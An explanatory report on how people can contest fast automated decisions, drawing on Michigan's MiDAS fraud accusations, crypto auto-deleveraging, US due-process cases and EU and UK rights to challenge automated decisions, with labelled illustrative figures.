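# Contesting decisions made at machine speed: rights, appeals and pacing rules

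## What it takes to contest a decision made at machine speed

Exchanges, banks, online platforms and public agencies leave many decisions to automated systems, and some of those decisions take effect before the people affected could read about them. Contesting a decision means formally demanding that someone reconsider, change or undo it. Appeals, complaints and lawsuits are ways to do this, but they developed for human decision-makers, who worked at roughly the same pace as the people who might object. When decisions are made much faster than people can object to them, a formal right to object may have no effect.

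Jason Doss, a worker in Michigan, learned that the state was penalising him for unemployment fraud only when he found that it had taken money from his paycheck in March 2015. When Bridge Michigan reported his case, the deductions were continuing and he still did not know what he was accused of doing. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, had generated the penalties. Northern Express described how MiDAS flagged another claimant, named Martin. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she actually earned each week. To use invented figures, if she earned $300 one week and $100 the next, she would report $200 for each week, and neither amount would match her employer's report. MiDAS classed the mismatch as fraud, no person checked it, and Martin learned the details only at the very end.

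According to Michigan Public (2022), the state wrongly accused about 40,000 people in this way between 2013 and 2015. Michigan Public (2017) reported the state's position that some of them had waited too long to appeal, so the decisions against them were legally final. The process did not have to take microseconds for money to be deducted from workers' paychecks before they received an explanation. *Machine speed* therefore means a pace relative to people, at which a decision takes effect before a person could notice it, understand it and respond.

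### Challenge, standing and participation

A person who contests a decision, or brings a *challenge*, formally demands that someone reconsider, change or undo it, as a worker does when he demands his wages back. *Participation* is taking part in making a decision or a rule, as residents do when they comment on a draft rule for detecting fraud. *Standing* is recognition as someone entitled to bring a challenge and receive an answer. Courts use the word for a narrower test of who may sue, but here it also covers appeals to a platform and complaints to a bank. The *reviewer* is the person or system that hears the challenge and can change the outcome.

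The power to change the outcome separates a challenge from a complaint that has no effect. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, define contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, makes a related distinction within European data-protection law, which gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, to express their opinion and to contest the decision. Sarra argues that if contesting meant only getting a human to look or voicing disagreement, the right to contest would be a "paper right" with no content of its own.

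### Why let people contest decisions

American proposals for regulating AI have mostly aimed to govern whole systems in advance. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal tradition that requires fair procedures from those who decide about other people's rights and property. As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises their argument, contestation lets people correct errors and injustices that come from opaque or biased systems, and it makes the system and its outcomes more legitimate.

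Kaminski's earlier article, *Binary Governance*, sorts concerns about algorithmic decisions into three kinds. Instrumental concerns are about consequences such as error and bias, dignitary concerns are about treating people as autonomous persons, and justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate. Each is a reason to let people contest decisions, since doing so catches errors, shows them respect, and makes those who hold power answer for how they use it. Kaminski argues that no single kind of regulation meets all three concerns, and so pairs individual rights with oversight of the system.

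The argument that people need hearings to correct errors becomes much weaker as the machine improves. If an agency cut its false accusations from 40,000 to 400, a sceptic could fairly say that good audits would find the remaining faults more cheaply than hearings. Each of the 400 people could still ask why nobody had heard them before taking their wages. Those who see contestation as quality control and those who see it as something owed to a person disagree mainly about how much weight that question deserves.

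Delay also affects the purposes of an appeal differently. A challenge that succeeds too late to help the person who brought it may still expose a fault that affects thousands of others, a benefit Landau and colleagues point out, and it may still force an agency to justify itself in public. An appeals process can therefore work tolerably as a source of information but hardly at all as a remedy.

### What a person can challenge

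In the familiar kind of appeal, someone contests a decision about one person, such as a penalty, a refused loan or a deleted post. If Martin wins her appeal, the agency corrects her file.

But the next claimant with a fortnightly paycheck still fails the same comparison, so people also need to be able to challenge the rule the system follows. Legal scholars whom Sarra discusses point out that individual decisions often follow from profiles of whole groups and from general policies, so an appeal confined to one case may never address the cause. The legal scholar Marco Almada proposes letting people contest the hypotheses and design choices behind a system while its makers are still building it, which overlaps with participating in the design.

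The hardest outcome to contest is one that many systems in a market produce together and nobody decides. This can happen in cryptocurrency markets with perpetual futures, which are contracts without an expiry date that let traders bet on a price with far more money than they put down. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives the example of a position in which a 10% fall would use up the trader's stake, so the exchange closes it once the price has fallen by 9%. If the price drops through the last percentage point before the exchange can sell, the loss exceeds the stake and somebody else must cover it. As a last resort, the exchange then closes the positions of traders who bet correctly, sometimes entirely, under a rule it has posted in advance, a practice known as autodeleveraging.

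*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) recounts that several major exchanges resorted to auto-deleveraging during the price shock of October 10–11, 2025. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* describes exchanges that could liquidate positions before their owners could react, and frozen interfaces that kept some traders from managing their risk at all.

Suppose a trader who bet correctly and lost her position wants to object. She can challenge the closing of her position if the exchange misapplied its rule, but if the software followed the published rule, a reviewer has nothing to correct. The crash itself resulted from many orders and forced sales, so there is no single decision to reconsider. She could ask the exchange or a regulator to cancel trades or to adopt a *pacing rule*, which slows, delays or pauses an automated process. The best-known kind is a *circuit breaker*, which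 automatically halts or limits activity once a set threshold is crossed. She could also challenge the autodeleveraging rule, especially the order in which it selects traders whose positions it closes. Moving to another exchange would not help much. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* cites an estimate by the researcher Chitra that 95% of trading in perpetuals takes place on exchanges that use the same kind of queue.

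### Four dimensions of speed

A system can be "too fast" in several ways, which call for different remedies. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) distinguishes four dimensions of algorithmic speed. Duration is how long the system takes to reach a judgment, timing is when it intervenes in the activity it judges, frequency is how often it judges, and lived time is how people experience the result.

The time a decision takes matters because human conduct unfolds over time. Susser imagines a post in which someone threatens to kill another person; later messages show that the target is a friend who had lured the writer to a surprise party. Language models better than those of 2022 will recognise more slang and satire, so part of Susser's complaint about clumsy moderation is out of date, but a filter that rules within a second still cannot consider messages that nobody has written yet. An appeal is often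 the first chance anyone has to judge such a post properly.

An automated decision can either prevent an act or respond to it afterwards. A bank's fraud software stops a payment before it leaves the account, and an upload filter blocks a post before it appears. Susser worries that as decision time approaches zero, prevention becomes the default without anyone having chosen it. The person who wanted to pay or speak bears the loss immediately, and a reviewer who agrees with them a week later may restore the payment after its deadline has passed.

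Borrowers could once expect their credit scores to change about once a month, Susser writes, but credit bureaus now adjust them constantly, which makes the scores harder to understand and contest. Someone who disputes Monday's score may get an answer about a number that lenders stopped using on Tuesday. Constant judgment also leaves people less time to notice that they are going wrong and to make up for a mistake.

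Susser admits that his discussion of lived time is speculative. He suggests that people need time to reflect on a decision before they can accept or resist it, and that if decisions come too fast and too often, people will feel unable to challenge them. At the extreme, people do not notice a decision at all, so they never challenge it.

Susser argues that speed places a burden on someone, though he does not consider it bad in itself. A defendant awaiting trial, for example, has good reason to want a quick one. Where people can appeal, a faster first decision may shift the work of careful thought to the appeals process, as happened when social media companies automated moderation and then had to build slow, elaborate channels for complaints. Slowness can also be a privilege. Susser cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2021 disclosure that Facebook gave politicians and celebrities an extra layer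 of human review before removing their posts. He also describes lenders who can remotely disable a car the moment a borrower misses a payment, which they do mainly to people with poor credit. The paper is conceptual and measures none of these effects, so designers cannot use it to estimate how many valid challenges a given increase in speed prevents.

### Markets of AI agents

The trading case may become less unusual. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as buying or negotiating, with little human involvement. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) foresee linked digital markets in which such agents deal mostly with one another. In one of their scenarios, two AI assistants that know their users' tastes try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives up the booking in exchange for virtual currency, which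 it later spends on something its user wants more.

Tomašev and colleagues project "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. If most people had an assistant that bargained for them, users might come to prefer faster and faster rounds of bargaining in the hope of better deals. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary research in which more capable assistants won better terms for their users, but that evidence bears on inequality between users. They support the predicted rise in frequency only with the comparison to share trading and its plausibility.

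If they are right, ordinary purchases would raise all the difficulties of contesting a market outcome. A user whose assistant conceded a little in each of several thousand bargains might end the year noticeably worse off, even though no single concession was worth appealing and no opponent had decided anything about her. Tomašev and colleagues expect that real-time human oversight "will often be impossible" and conclude that people must set guardrails beforehand.

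### Challenge time and permanence time

Two working terms help to organize the ways of dealing with these problems, though neither is established in law or research. *Challenge time* is the total time a person needs to learn of a decision, prepare a challenge and get an answer. *Permanence time* is the time after which nobody can fully undo the decision's effects. A challenge can change the outcome only if challenge time is shorter than permanence time.

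In an invented case, an agency's software stops a tenant's benefit on day 0, and the letter arrives on day 12. The tenant needs 20 days to find payslips and get advice, and the reviewer needs another 30, so the answer comes on day 62. The tenant wins the appeal, but 22 days earlier, on day 40, they lost the flat over unpaid rent and another household moved in.

| Arrangement | Learning of it | Preparing | Waiting for the answer | Challenge time | Permanence time |
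|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 12 days | 20 days | 30 days | 62 days | 40 days |
| Faster notice, help and review | 2 days | 10 days | 14 days | 26 days | 40 days |
| Benefit continues for 30 days | 12 days | 20 days | 30 days | 62 days | 70 days |

The agency can shorten challenge time. If it gives notice by phone within two days, has the disputed payslips already in the file and sets the reviewer a firm deadline, the answer comes on day 26, two weeks before the tenant would lose the flat. Or it can lengthen permanence time with a *hold*, which suspends one decision's effects while a challenge is possible or pending. If the benefit continues for 30 days, the tenant loses the flat on day 70 at the earliest, eight days after even the slow appeal is decided. The agency would also pay an extra month of benefit to people whom the software had judged correctly. If the agency does neither,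 it can only compensate the tenant afterwards, by paying the arrears on day 62 and perhaps something for the move, and the tenant does not get the flat back.

What triggers the hold matters as much as its length. If the hold begins only when the tenant files, on day 32, it stops the clock with eight days left. A tenant who took 30 days to prepare would file on day 42, too late for the hold to help. Preparation is also the step an agency's timetable is most likely to underestimate, because it depends on the person. Gadiraju, Bozzon and colleagues interviewed 21 people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and found that people needed help making sense of a decision, support in contesting it and clarity about who was responsible.

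Passing the test does not guarantee protection, because a reviewer can meet the deadline by answering on day 26 without reading the file. The effects of a decision can also become permanent at different times, as they did in Michigan. The state could refund wages, and did repay money it had taken, but it could not undo the twelve-hour days that one accused person told Michigan Public they had worked, short of sleep, during the deductions. The law also sets deadlines for suing. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court held that people could sue if they had filed, or given notice, within six months of losing wages or tax refunds (WKAR, 2019). Counting from the loss helps people who, like Doss, first learn of the decision when the money is taken.

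The fastest decisions take effect before a person can object, so speeding up the challenge process doesn't help. An exchange closes a winning position in real time, and even with immediate notice, a trader can't object in under a second. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that recovering money later through legal or institutional discretion is also often infeasible where users hold crypto assets directly. Traders in that market have to rely on delays built into the system, compensation the exchange has promised in advance, or influence over its rule for closing positions before the next crash.

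### Rival answers

People who accept that the problem is real disagree about how to address it. Some favor human review, which helps only if there are enough reviewers, working quickly enough, to respond before the harm becomes hard to undo. Others would slow the systems down, and Susser places his own work alongside calls for deliberate "friction" in design. The objection is that this delays everyone, including people whom a fast decision would have helped. A newer proposal would give each person an *AI representative*, an AI agent that negotiates or brings challenges on that person's behalf. It could cut days of preparation to minutes, but if the stronger assistant wins, as in research that Tomašev and colleagues cite, it may also carry existing inequalities into the appeal. Compensating people afterwards lets the machine run at full speed, but it is slow. The Michigan claimants sued in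 2015, according to State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022), and a court approved their $20 million settlement, for about 3,000 people, only in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). Giving people influence over the rules lets them act before any decision is made, but requires them to foresee harms they have not yet suffered. The bleakest view is that people's standing to contest decisions will not last, because institutions that wait for people will lose business to institutions that do not. Tomašev and colleagues expect that real-time oversight will often be impossible, which lends that view some support, although they take it as a reason to build the safeguards early.

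## Sorting decisions by when a person must be heard

An institution can hear a person before a decision takes effect, soon afterwards, or later, when it can only repair the damage. Hearing everyone first would protect people best, but agencies would keep paying benefits to people who are not entitled to them, and stolen money would leave banks before the hearings took place. Designers therefore have to sort decisions by when the person must be heard. American courts have done this for more than a century, because the US Constitution forbids government to take a person's life, liberty or property without *due process of law*. This duty applies to public bodies and generally not to private banks or platforms, but the courts' reasons for requiring a hearing at one time rather than another are useful to anyone making the same choice.

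### When the hearing has to come first

In the leading case, the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New Yorkers on welfare sued after officials stopped their payments or threatened to. By the time the case reached the Court, the city had a fairly careful procedure. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified had to discuss it with them and persuade a supervisor. The recipient then got a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could submit a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, the money stopped at once. The recipient could still demand a full hearing before an independent state officer, and if they won, the state repaid everything it had withheld.

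The Court had to decide only whether welfare recipients must get a hearing in person before their payments stopped. It held that they must, because wrongly ending an eligible person's welfare may take away "the very means by which to live while he waits." The Court added that someone looking for food and rent is in a poor position to fight a bureaucracy. Cutting off benefits therefore lengthens what this report calls challenge time. State rules promised a hearing within 10 working days after the cutoff and a decision within another 12, but counsel conceded at argument that officials did not keep to those limits.

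The hearing could be less formal than a trial, but the recipient needed notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to question hostile witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer, though not a publicly funded one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing. Written objections were not enough, since most recipients could not write well enough to argue a case, and a recipient writing a letter cannot respond to whatever is troubling the official.

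The city argued that stopping payments immediately saved public money, and that requiring hearings first would lead to many more hearings for little gain, since most people accepted the decision anyway. The Court accepted that the state would probably never recover money it paid to ineligible people before a hearing, but thought that prompt hearings and better use of staff would limit the cost. Justice Hugo Black dissented, writing that more than nine million Americans received some form of public assistance and that the government would now have to keep paying some of them money it had never owed. He also complained that the majority's weighing of interests gave no sign of "what tomorrow's balance will be."

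### Why disability benefits came out differently

Six years later the Court gave a fuller account of the balance. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to say that it thought his disability had ended. He disagreed in writing, and the payments stopped. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for a majority that found this sufficient without a hearing beforehand. Courts, he wrote, should generally consider three factors:

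- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would require.

On the private interest, Powell noted that disability benefits do not depend on need. A worker who loses them may have savings, a spouse's wages or other public assistance. He admitted that workers waited more than a year between losing benefits and getting a decision after a hearing, and that the hardship could be significant, but he thought the hardship was likely to be less than a welfare recipient's.

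Powell also thought errors were less likely in disability cases. Welfare cases often depend on whether someone is telling the truth, which is hard to judge on paper, while disability cases depend mostly on medical reports, X-rays and test results, which doctors can set out well in writing. The agency also sent each recipient a summary of its evidence, let a representative read the whole file and invited a reply before it acted. Finally, Powell expected nearly everyone to ask for a hearing if benefits continued until it was held. He warned that, because the budget was limited, the cost of protecting people who turned out not to qualify might "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

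The two cases leave room for something between a near-trial and no hearing at all. Eldridge had notice and a chance to answer before he lost anything, and a full hearing was available later. A short exchange can be enough where the likely mistake is simple. The Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978) concerned a couple whose new house had two sets of gas and electricity meters. The city utility billed them for both and cut them off five times in about a year, while the wife tried in good faith to find out why and got no satisfactory explanation. The Court required the utility, before cutting off the supply, to tell customers how to dispute a bill and to let them talk to an employee who could correct it. It held that suing later was no substitute, because losing heat or light for any appreciable time is a "uniquely final deprivation". The Court likewise settled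 on a limited hearing before dismissal and a more thorough one afterward in *Loudermill*, a later case about public employees that it recounts in *Gilbert v. Homar*.

### When the institution may act first

According to FindLaw's summary of *Fuentes v. Shevin*, a case about repossessed stoves and beds, even a temporary loss of property normally calls for notice and an opportunity to be heard first. The exceptions mostly involve danger to other people.

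In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a city could seize and destroy food unfit to eat without holding a hearing first. City inspectors had said that 47 barrels of poultry were rotten and demanded that the company hand them over to be destroyed. The company refused, saying that the poultry was sound and would keep in cold storage for another three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing. It also argued that destroying the poultry would destroy the evidence. The Court reasoned that unfit food endangers lives and that whether to require notice first was largely for the legislature to decide, even if the food could keep. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that the food had been bad.

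Putting that burden on the officials answers part of the company's complaint, but a jury that cannot inspect the poultry has to rely heavily on the inspectors' word. An automated system can avoid this problem by keeping the record it acted on, even when it cannot wait. The case also shows how officials can use an emergency power beyond the emergency. When the company refused to hand over the barrels, the city shut down its entire warehouse business, which the Court called arbitrary and "wholly indefensible". Similarly, a bank that suspects one payment has a much better reason to stop that payment than to freeze the customer's whole account.

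Acting before a hearing also requires some assurance that the action has a basis. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the federal deposit insurer to suspend a bank president without a prior hearing after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The Court relied on the public's important interest in safe banks and on the grand jury's independent finding of probable cause. A fraud score offers much weaker assurance, particularly when the system that produced the score also imposes the penalty, as MiDAS did in Michigan.

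The *Mallen* opinion also dealt with how long a person can wait for a later hearing. Courts should consider the harm the delay causes, the government's reason for it, and the likelihood that the interim decision was mistaken. The statute allowed 30 days to hold the hearing and another 60 to decide, and the Court accepted the full 90, partly because a suspended banker also has an interest in an unrushed decision. Ninety days would be far too long if a machine had frozen someone's only bank account because of a pattern in their spending.

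### A rule of thumb

These considerations suggest a rough rule for sorting large numbers of decisions. It is illustrative: no court applies it, and all the figures below are invented. Hold a decision when

**p × c × u × L > D**

where *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *c* the chance that a challenge catches the error in time, *u* the share of the loss that nobody can restore later, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, and *D* the cost per decision of holding and hearing. *D* is an average over every decision the institution holds, including the correct ones and those that nobody contests.

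The left side is the loss that a hold can be expected to prevent. A hold doesn't help people whom the system judged correctly or people who never object. For someone who objects and wins, it prevents only the part of the loss that a later refund would not cover, so the benefit depends on *u*. Among Powell's factors, the private interest corresponds to *L* and *u*, the risk of error and value of safeguards to *p* and *c*, and the government's interest to *D*.

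| Decision | p | c | u | L | Expected saving from a hold | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | 2% | 50% | 40% | £5,000 | £20 | £3 | Hold |
| Blocking a payment as fraud | 2% | 50% | 40% | £5,000 | £20 | £60 | Act first, hear quickly |
| Ranking an advert | 20% | 50% | 100% | £0.01 | £0.001 | £3 | No individual hearing |

Suppose a bank closes 10,000 accounts. At these rates, 200 closures are mistaken and customers successfully contest 100 of them in time, each avoiding a £2,000 loss that no later payment could restore. This saves £200,000, while holding and hearing all 10,000 cases costs £30,000. The saving depends on the hold lasting until the bank answers. If the bank keeps the accounts open for a week but takes a month to answer, *c* and the saving both fall to about zero.

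Putting a fraud block on hold would let the suspicious payment go through while the customer contests the block. Most of the £60 is money that thieves would get away with, so the bank should block first. But the customer's loss grows while they wait. If an answer within the hour cut the share that can't be restored from 40% to 5%, the expected saving would be £17.50 per block (2% × 50% × 35% × £5,000), and quick review would be worth up to that amount.

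A hearing about one advert's position would cost 3,000 times its expected savings, but the advertiser may still have good reason to challenge the ranking rule.

For the remaining decisions, later repair is enough. If a company overcharges a customer by £10 and will certainly refund it with interest, *u* is close to zero and a hold or an urgent hearing would achieve little. Later repair is also the only option when nobody could be heard in time, as when an exchange closes a trader's position in under a second, but it is then a poor substitute for a timely hearing. How to pay for such losses, and how to delay a decision without stopping everything else, are separate design questions.

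### Where the rule can go wrong

Nobody knows *p* when a system starts, and complaints are a bad way to find out, because an error against someone who gives up looks the same as a correct decision. In Eldridge's case, the two sides disagreed about what the existing appeals showed. Powell cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among the reconsidered decisions that people appealed further. Reversals were 12.2% of all decisions to deny benefits, or 3.3% excluding reversals at the earlier reconsideration stage, which typically took two months. He put limited trust in these figures because claimants could add new evidence at every stage, and a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been unreasonable when officials made it.

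Defenders of the rule can reply that a designer rarely needs to know *p* exactly. With the other figures fixed, holding account closures is the better choice whenever more than 0.3% of them are wrong, so estimates of 3.3% and 58.6% lead to the same decision. For the fraud block the threshold is 6%, so estimates of 3.3% and 12.2% lead to different decisions. The bank could estimate *p* by checking a random sample of its decisions, whether or not anyone had complained. The checkers would need to contact the people concerned, because an auditor who read only Martin's file in Michigan would have seen the same mismatch that MiDAS flagged.

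Money is also a poor measure of some losses. A £50 payment may be a week's food for one person and barely noticeable to another, and no sum covers the insult of being called a fraud without a chance to answer. As the machine improves, *p* falls and the formula stops requiring hearings beforehand. Defenders can say that the formula settles only when someone is heard, and that everyone should still get a hearing before the decision becomes final, as Powell insisted. They can also add an absolute rule, close to the Court's in *Goldberg*, that nobody loses the means to live before a hearing. That is sensible, but defenders who add it concede that the formula should not decide the most serious cases.

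Small losses present nearly the opposite problem. A billion advert rankings would, on the figures above, contain 200 million errors and cost advertisers £2 million, although no single error would justify a letter, let alone a hearing. Defenders would apply the same comparison to the ranking rule instead of to each error. If a £20,000 review had even a 5% chance of finding and fixing a fault that cost £2 million, its expected benefit would be £100,000. But someone must have the right to request that review, and an advertiser who has lost a few pounds has little reason to do so.

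Averages can hide the people whom a decision hurts most. Powell wrote that procedures should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Justice William Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, dissented in Eldridge's case. He cited reports that the lender had foreclosed on the family's home, that their furniture had been repossessed, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. According to a footnote in the majority opinion, disabled workers' families had average liquid assets of $4,862 in 1965, but the median was $940, so half of them had that much or less.

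In the fraud example, an average loss of £5,000 could come from 95 people who would each lose £1,000 and five who would each lose £81,000. The expected saving from a hold is £4 for each of the 95 and £324 for each of the five. If *D* is £60, using the average would mean acting first against everyone, while using the separate figures would mean holding for the five.

The defenders propose sorting people as well as decisions. The benefit system already did this to some extent. About 480,000 of the roughly two million disabled workers on Social Security also received a means-tested benefit from a programme that offered a hearing before payments stopped. Separate treatment works only if the institution can find the people who need it before it acts. It could grant an immediate hold to anyone who reports serious hardship and check the claim afterwards, but this would raise *D* because some claims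 would be false. Eldridge received his warning letter in time to make such a claim, but the agency asked him for evidence about his health, and the risk to his home did not affect when the payments would stop.

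## Giving people a right to challenge and notice they can use

George Eldridge received a warning before his disability benefits stopped, could answer it in writing and could demand a full hearing later, because the law required a particular agency to deal with him. A person rejected by a bank's or employer's software needs a similar right, and enough information to use it. The European Union and the United Kingdom have enacted several such rights, each with its own conditions.

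### The rights available in late 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if legislation authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) points out that the regulation does not set out a procedure for contesting a decision.

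The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap. Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency. The agency could claim that it had made no decision, and the lender could claim that a person had made it. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

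The same court ruled on a similar right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

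In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22, in its digital omnibus package, to make clear that an organisation may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would shift the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin only once Parliament had agreed its own position, so the original Article 22 still applied.

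The Council also wants to clarify when organisations may treat a request for personal data as excessive. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends many nearly identical requests solely to cause harm. The condition about intent matters to anyone collecting evidence, because a borrower whose credit score changes every week may have good reason to send the same request every week.

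Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers significant decisions that people believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, where the organisation relied on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The right applies even when a person made the final decision. But it only entitles people to learn what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, so anyone who wants the decision changed has to rely on another right.

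A separate omnibus on AI postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law) says it was adopted on 29 June 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for the duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, which was due to apply from August 2026, so the delay does not obviously affect it. But the right depends on whether a system counts as high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. An organisation could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 until December 2027.

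People may also not know that they have anything to ask about. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert records that the provisional deal on the AI omnibus, reached on 7 May 2026, set new application dates for this duty.

The UK loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law and removed the general prohibition, except for decisions that use especially sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so it should still count if an employee approves whatever the software recommends.

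The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as delivery services, sets a firmer timetable. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Workers in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

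| Law | Who can use it | What triggers the right | Deadline for an answer | Does the decision wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person whose data the organisation used | A solely automated decision with significant effects | One month, which the organisation can extend by two | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | A significant decision that relied on certain high-risk AI | None stated | No |
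| UK Act of 2025 | The person whose data the organisation used | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | None in the new articles | No |
| Platform Work Directive | The platform worker, or a representative where national law allows | A decision that software took or supported | Two weeks for a review | No |

None of these rights automatically suspends the decision. A GDPR provision comes close. It lets people who dispute the accuracy of their data require the organisation to restrict its use while it checks, but it does not restore a benefit or reopen an account. The tenant in the earlier example could not file before day 32 and lost the flat on day 40, so an answer at the ordinary one-month deadline would come too late.

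### What a usable notice contains

The 21 interviews about holiday rentals mentioned earlier concerned software that Amsterdam planned to use to help inspectors decide which reports to investigate first, but never put into service. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked the participants, who had all rented out their homes, to imagine that the software had flagged them. Each participant received a sheet describing the system's purpose, data and workings, along with the factors behind their result. For example, the street code had added 3.87 to the risk, and a field showing whether the person who reported them was anonymous had added 2.5.

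These numbers did not help. One participant said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." All 21 wanted above all to know why the system had flagged them, because their next step depended on the reason. Someone who had broken the rules might accept the penalty, while someone who had rented out their home with a licence could send the licence. People who had never rented out their homes had the hardest task, because they had to prove they had not done it. Some participants began to question the system itself, but only in this last situation.

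A useful notice has to make a specific claim that the person can disprove. An owner who reads "A neighbour reported paying guests at your address from 3 to 9 May, and we have no licence for those dates" knows to look for a licence or for proof of who was staying there. "Our system identified a high risk of an undeclared rental" contains no such claim.

The notice also has to state the rule behind the decision. Dignum and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which shows that the decision was acceptable under the relevant rules. A bank can explain that it refused a loan because of the applicant's age, but that may only show it broke discrimination law. To justify the refusal, it would have to point to a permitted policy, such as requiring borrowers to repay before they retire. Knowing the rule also lets people argue that the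 organisation applied the wrong one, or misapplied it, for example by counting an adult child as a dependant.

For the tenant whose benefit an agency stops, a notice along these lines would fit on one page (the details are invented):

- **The decision and its date.** Your housing benefit will stop on 14 March. Software made this decision.
- **The facts and their source.** Your employer reported on 3 March that you earned £1,450 in February.
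- **The rule.** People in your household category cannot receive the benefit if they earn more than £1,200 a month.
- **What would change the result.** Send us a payslip showing lower earnings, or tell us if the payment covered more than one month.
- **How to challenge it.** Reply by 11 April. If you reply before 14 March, we will keep paying until a named officer has answered.

More detail can follow for those who want it. Interviewees who knew little about AI mostly did not know what they would do with a description of the model, while those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to examine how its makers had developed it. Several participants suggested consulting a lawyer or an AI expert. A short first page with a technical annex would suit both the person and an adviser. One participant asked for something similar, a diagram of his case with everything else at the end. The interviews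 are limited because none of the participants had actually lost money or had to meet a deadline.

The deadline should run from the day the notice arrives. If the tenant instead had 30 days from the decision, a notice that arrived on day 12 would leave only 18 days to do 20 days' work.

Explanations can also make people feel better treated without improving their chances of changing a decision. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports a crowdsourced study in which explanations and appeal mechanisms made decision processes seem fairer. That has some value to the people affected, but an organisation could achieve it with friendly letters and an appeals office that never changes a decision.

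### Why explanations support only weak challenges

Engineers often explain a decision with a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have changed the result, such as "we would have approved the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". These statements are easy to produce, and a customer can understand them without knowing how the model works. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court suggested that telling someone how far different personal data would have changed the result might be a clear enough explanation. Two papers from 2026 show why such an explanation may still be a poor basis for a challenge.

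Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, compare what an explanation shows with what a person would need to prove. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns £29,900 and tells her it would have approved her at £30,000. She replies that a lender should treat two such similar people alike. Even if she is right, it follows only that the bank's model is wrong about one of them. It may be wrong to approve the imaginary applicant who earns £30,000, in which case the bank was right to refuse the real one.

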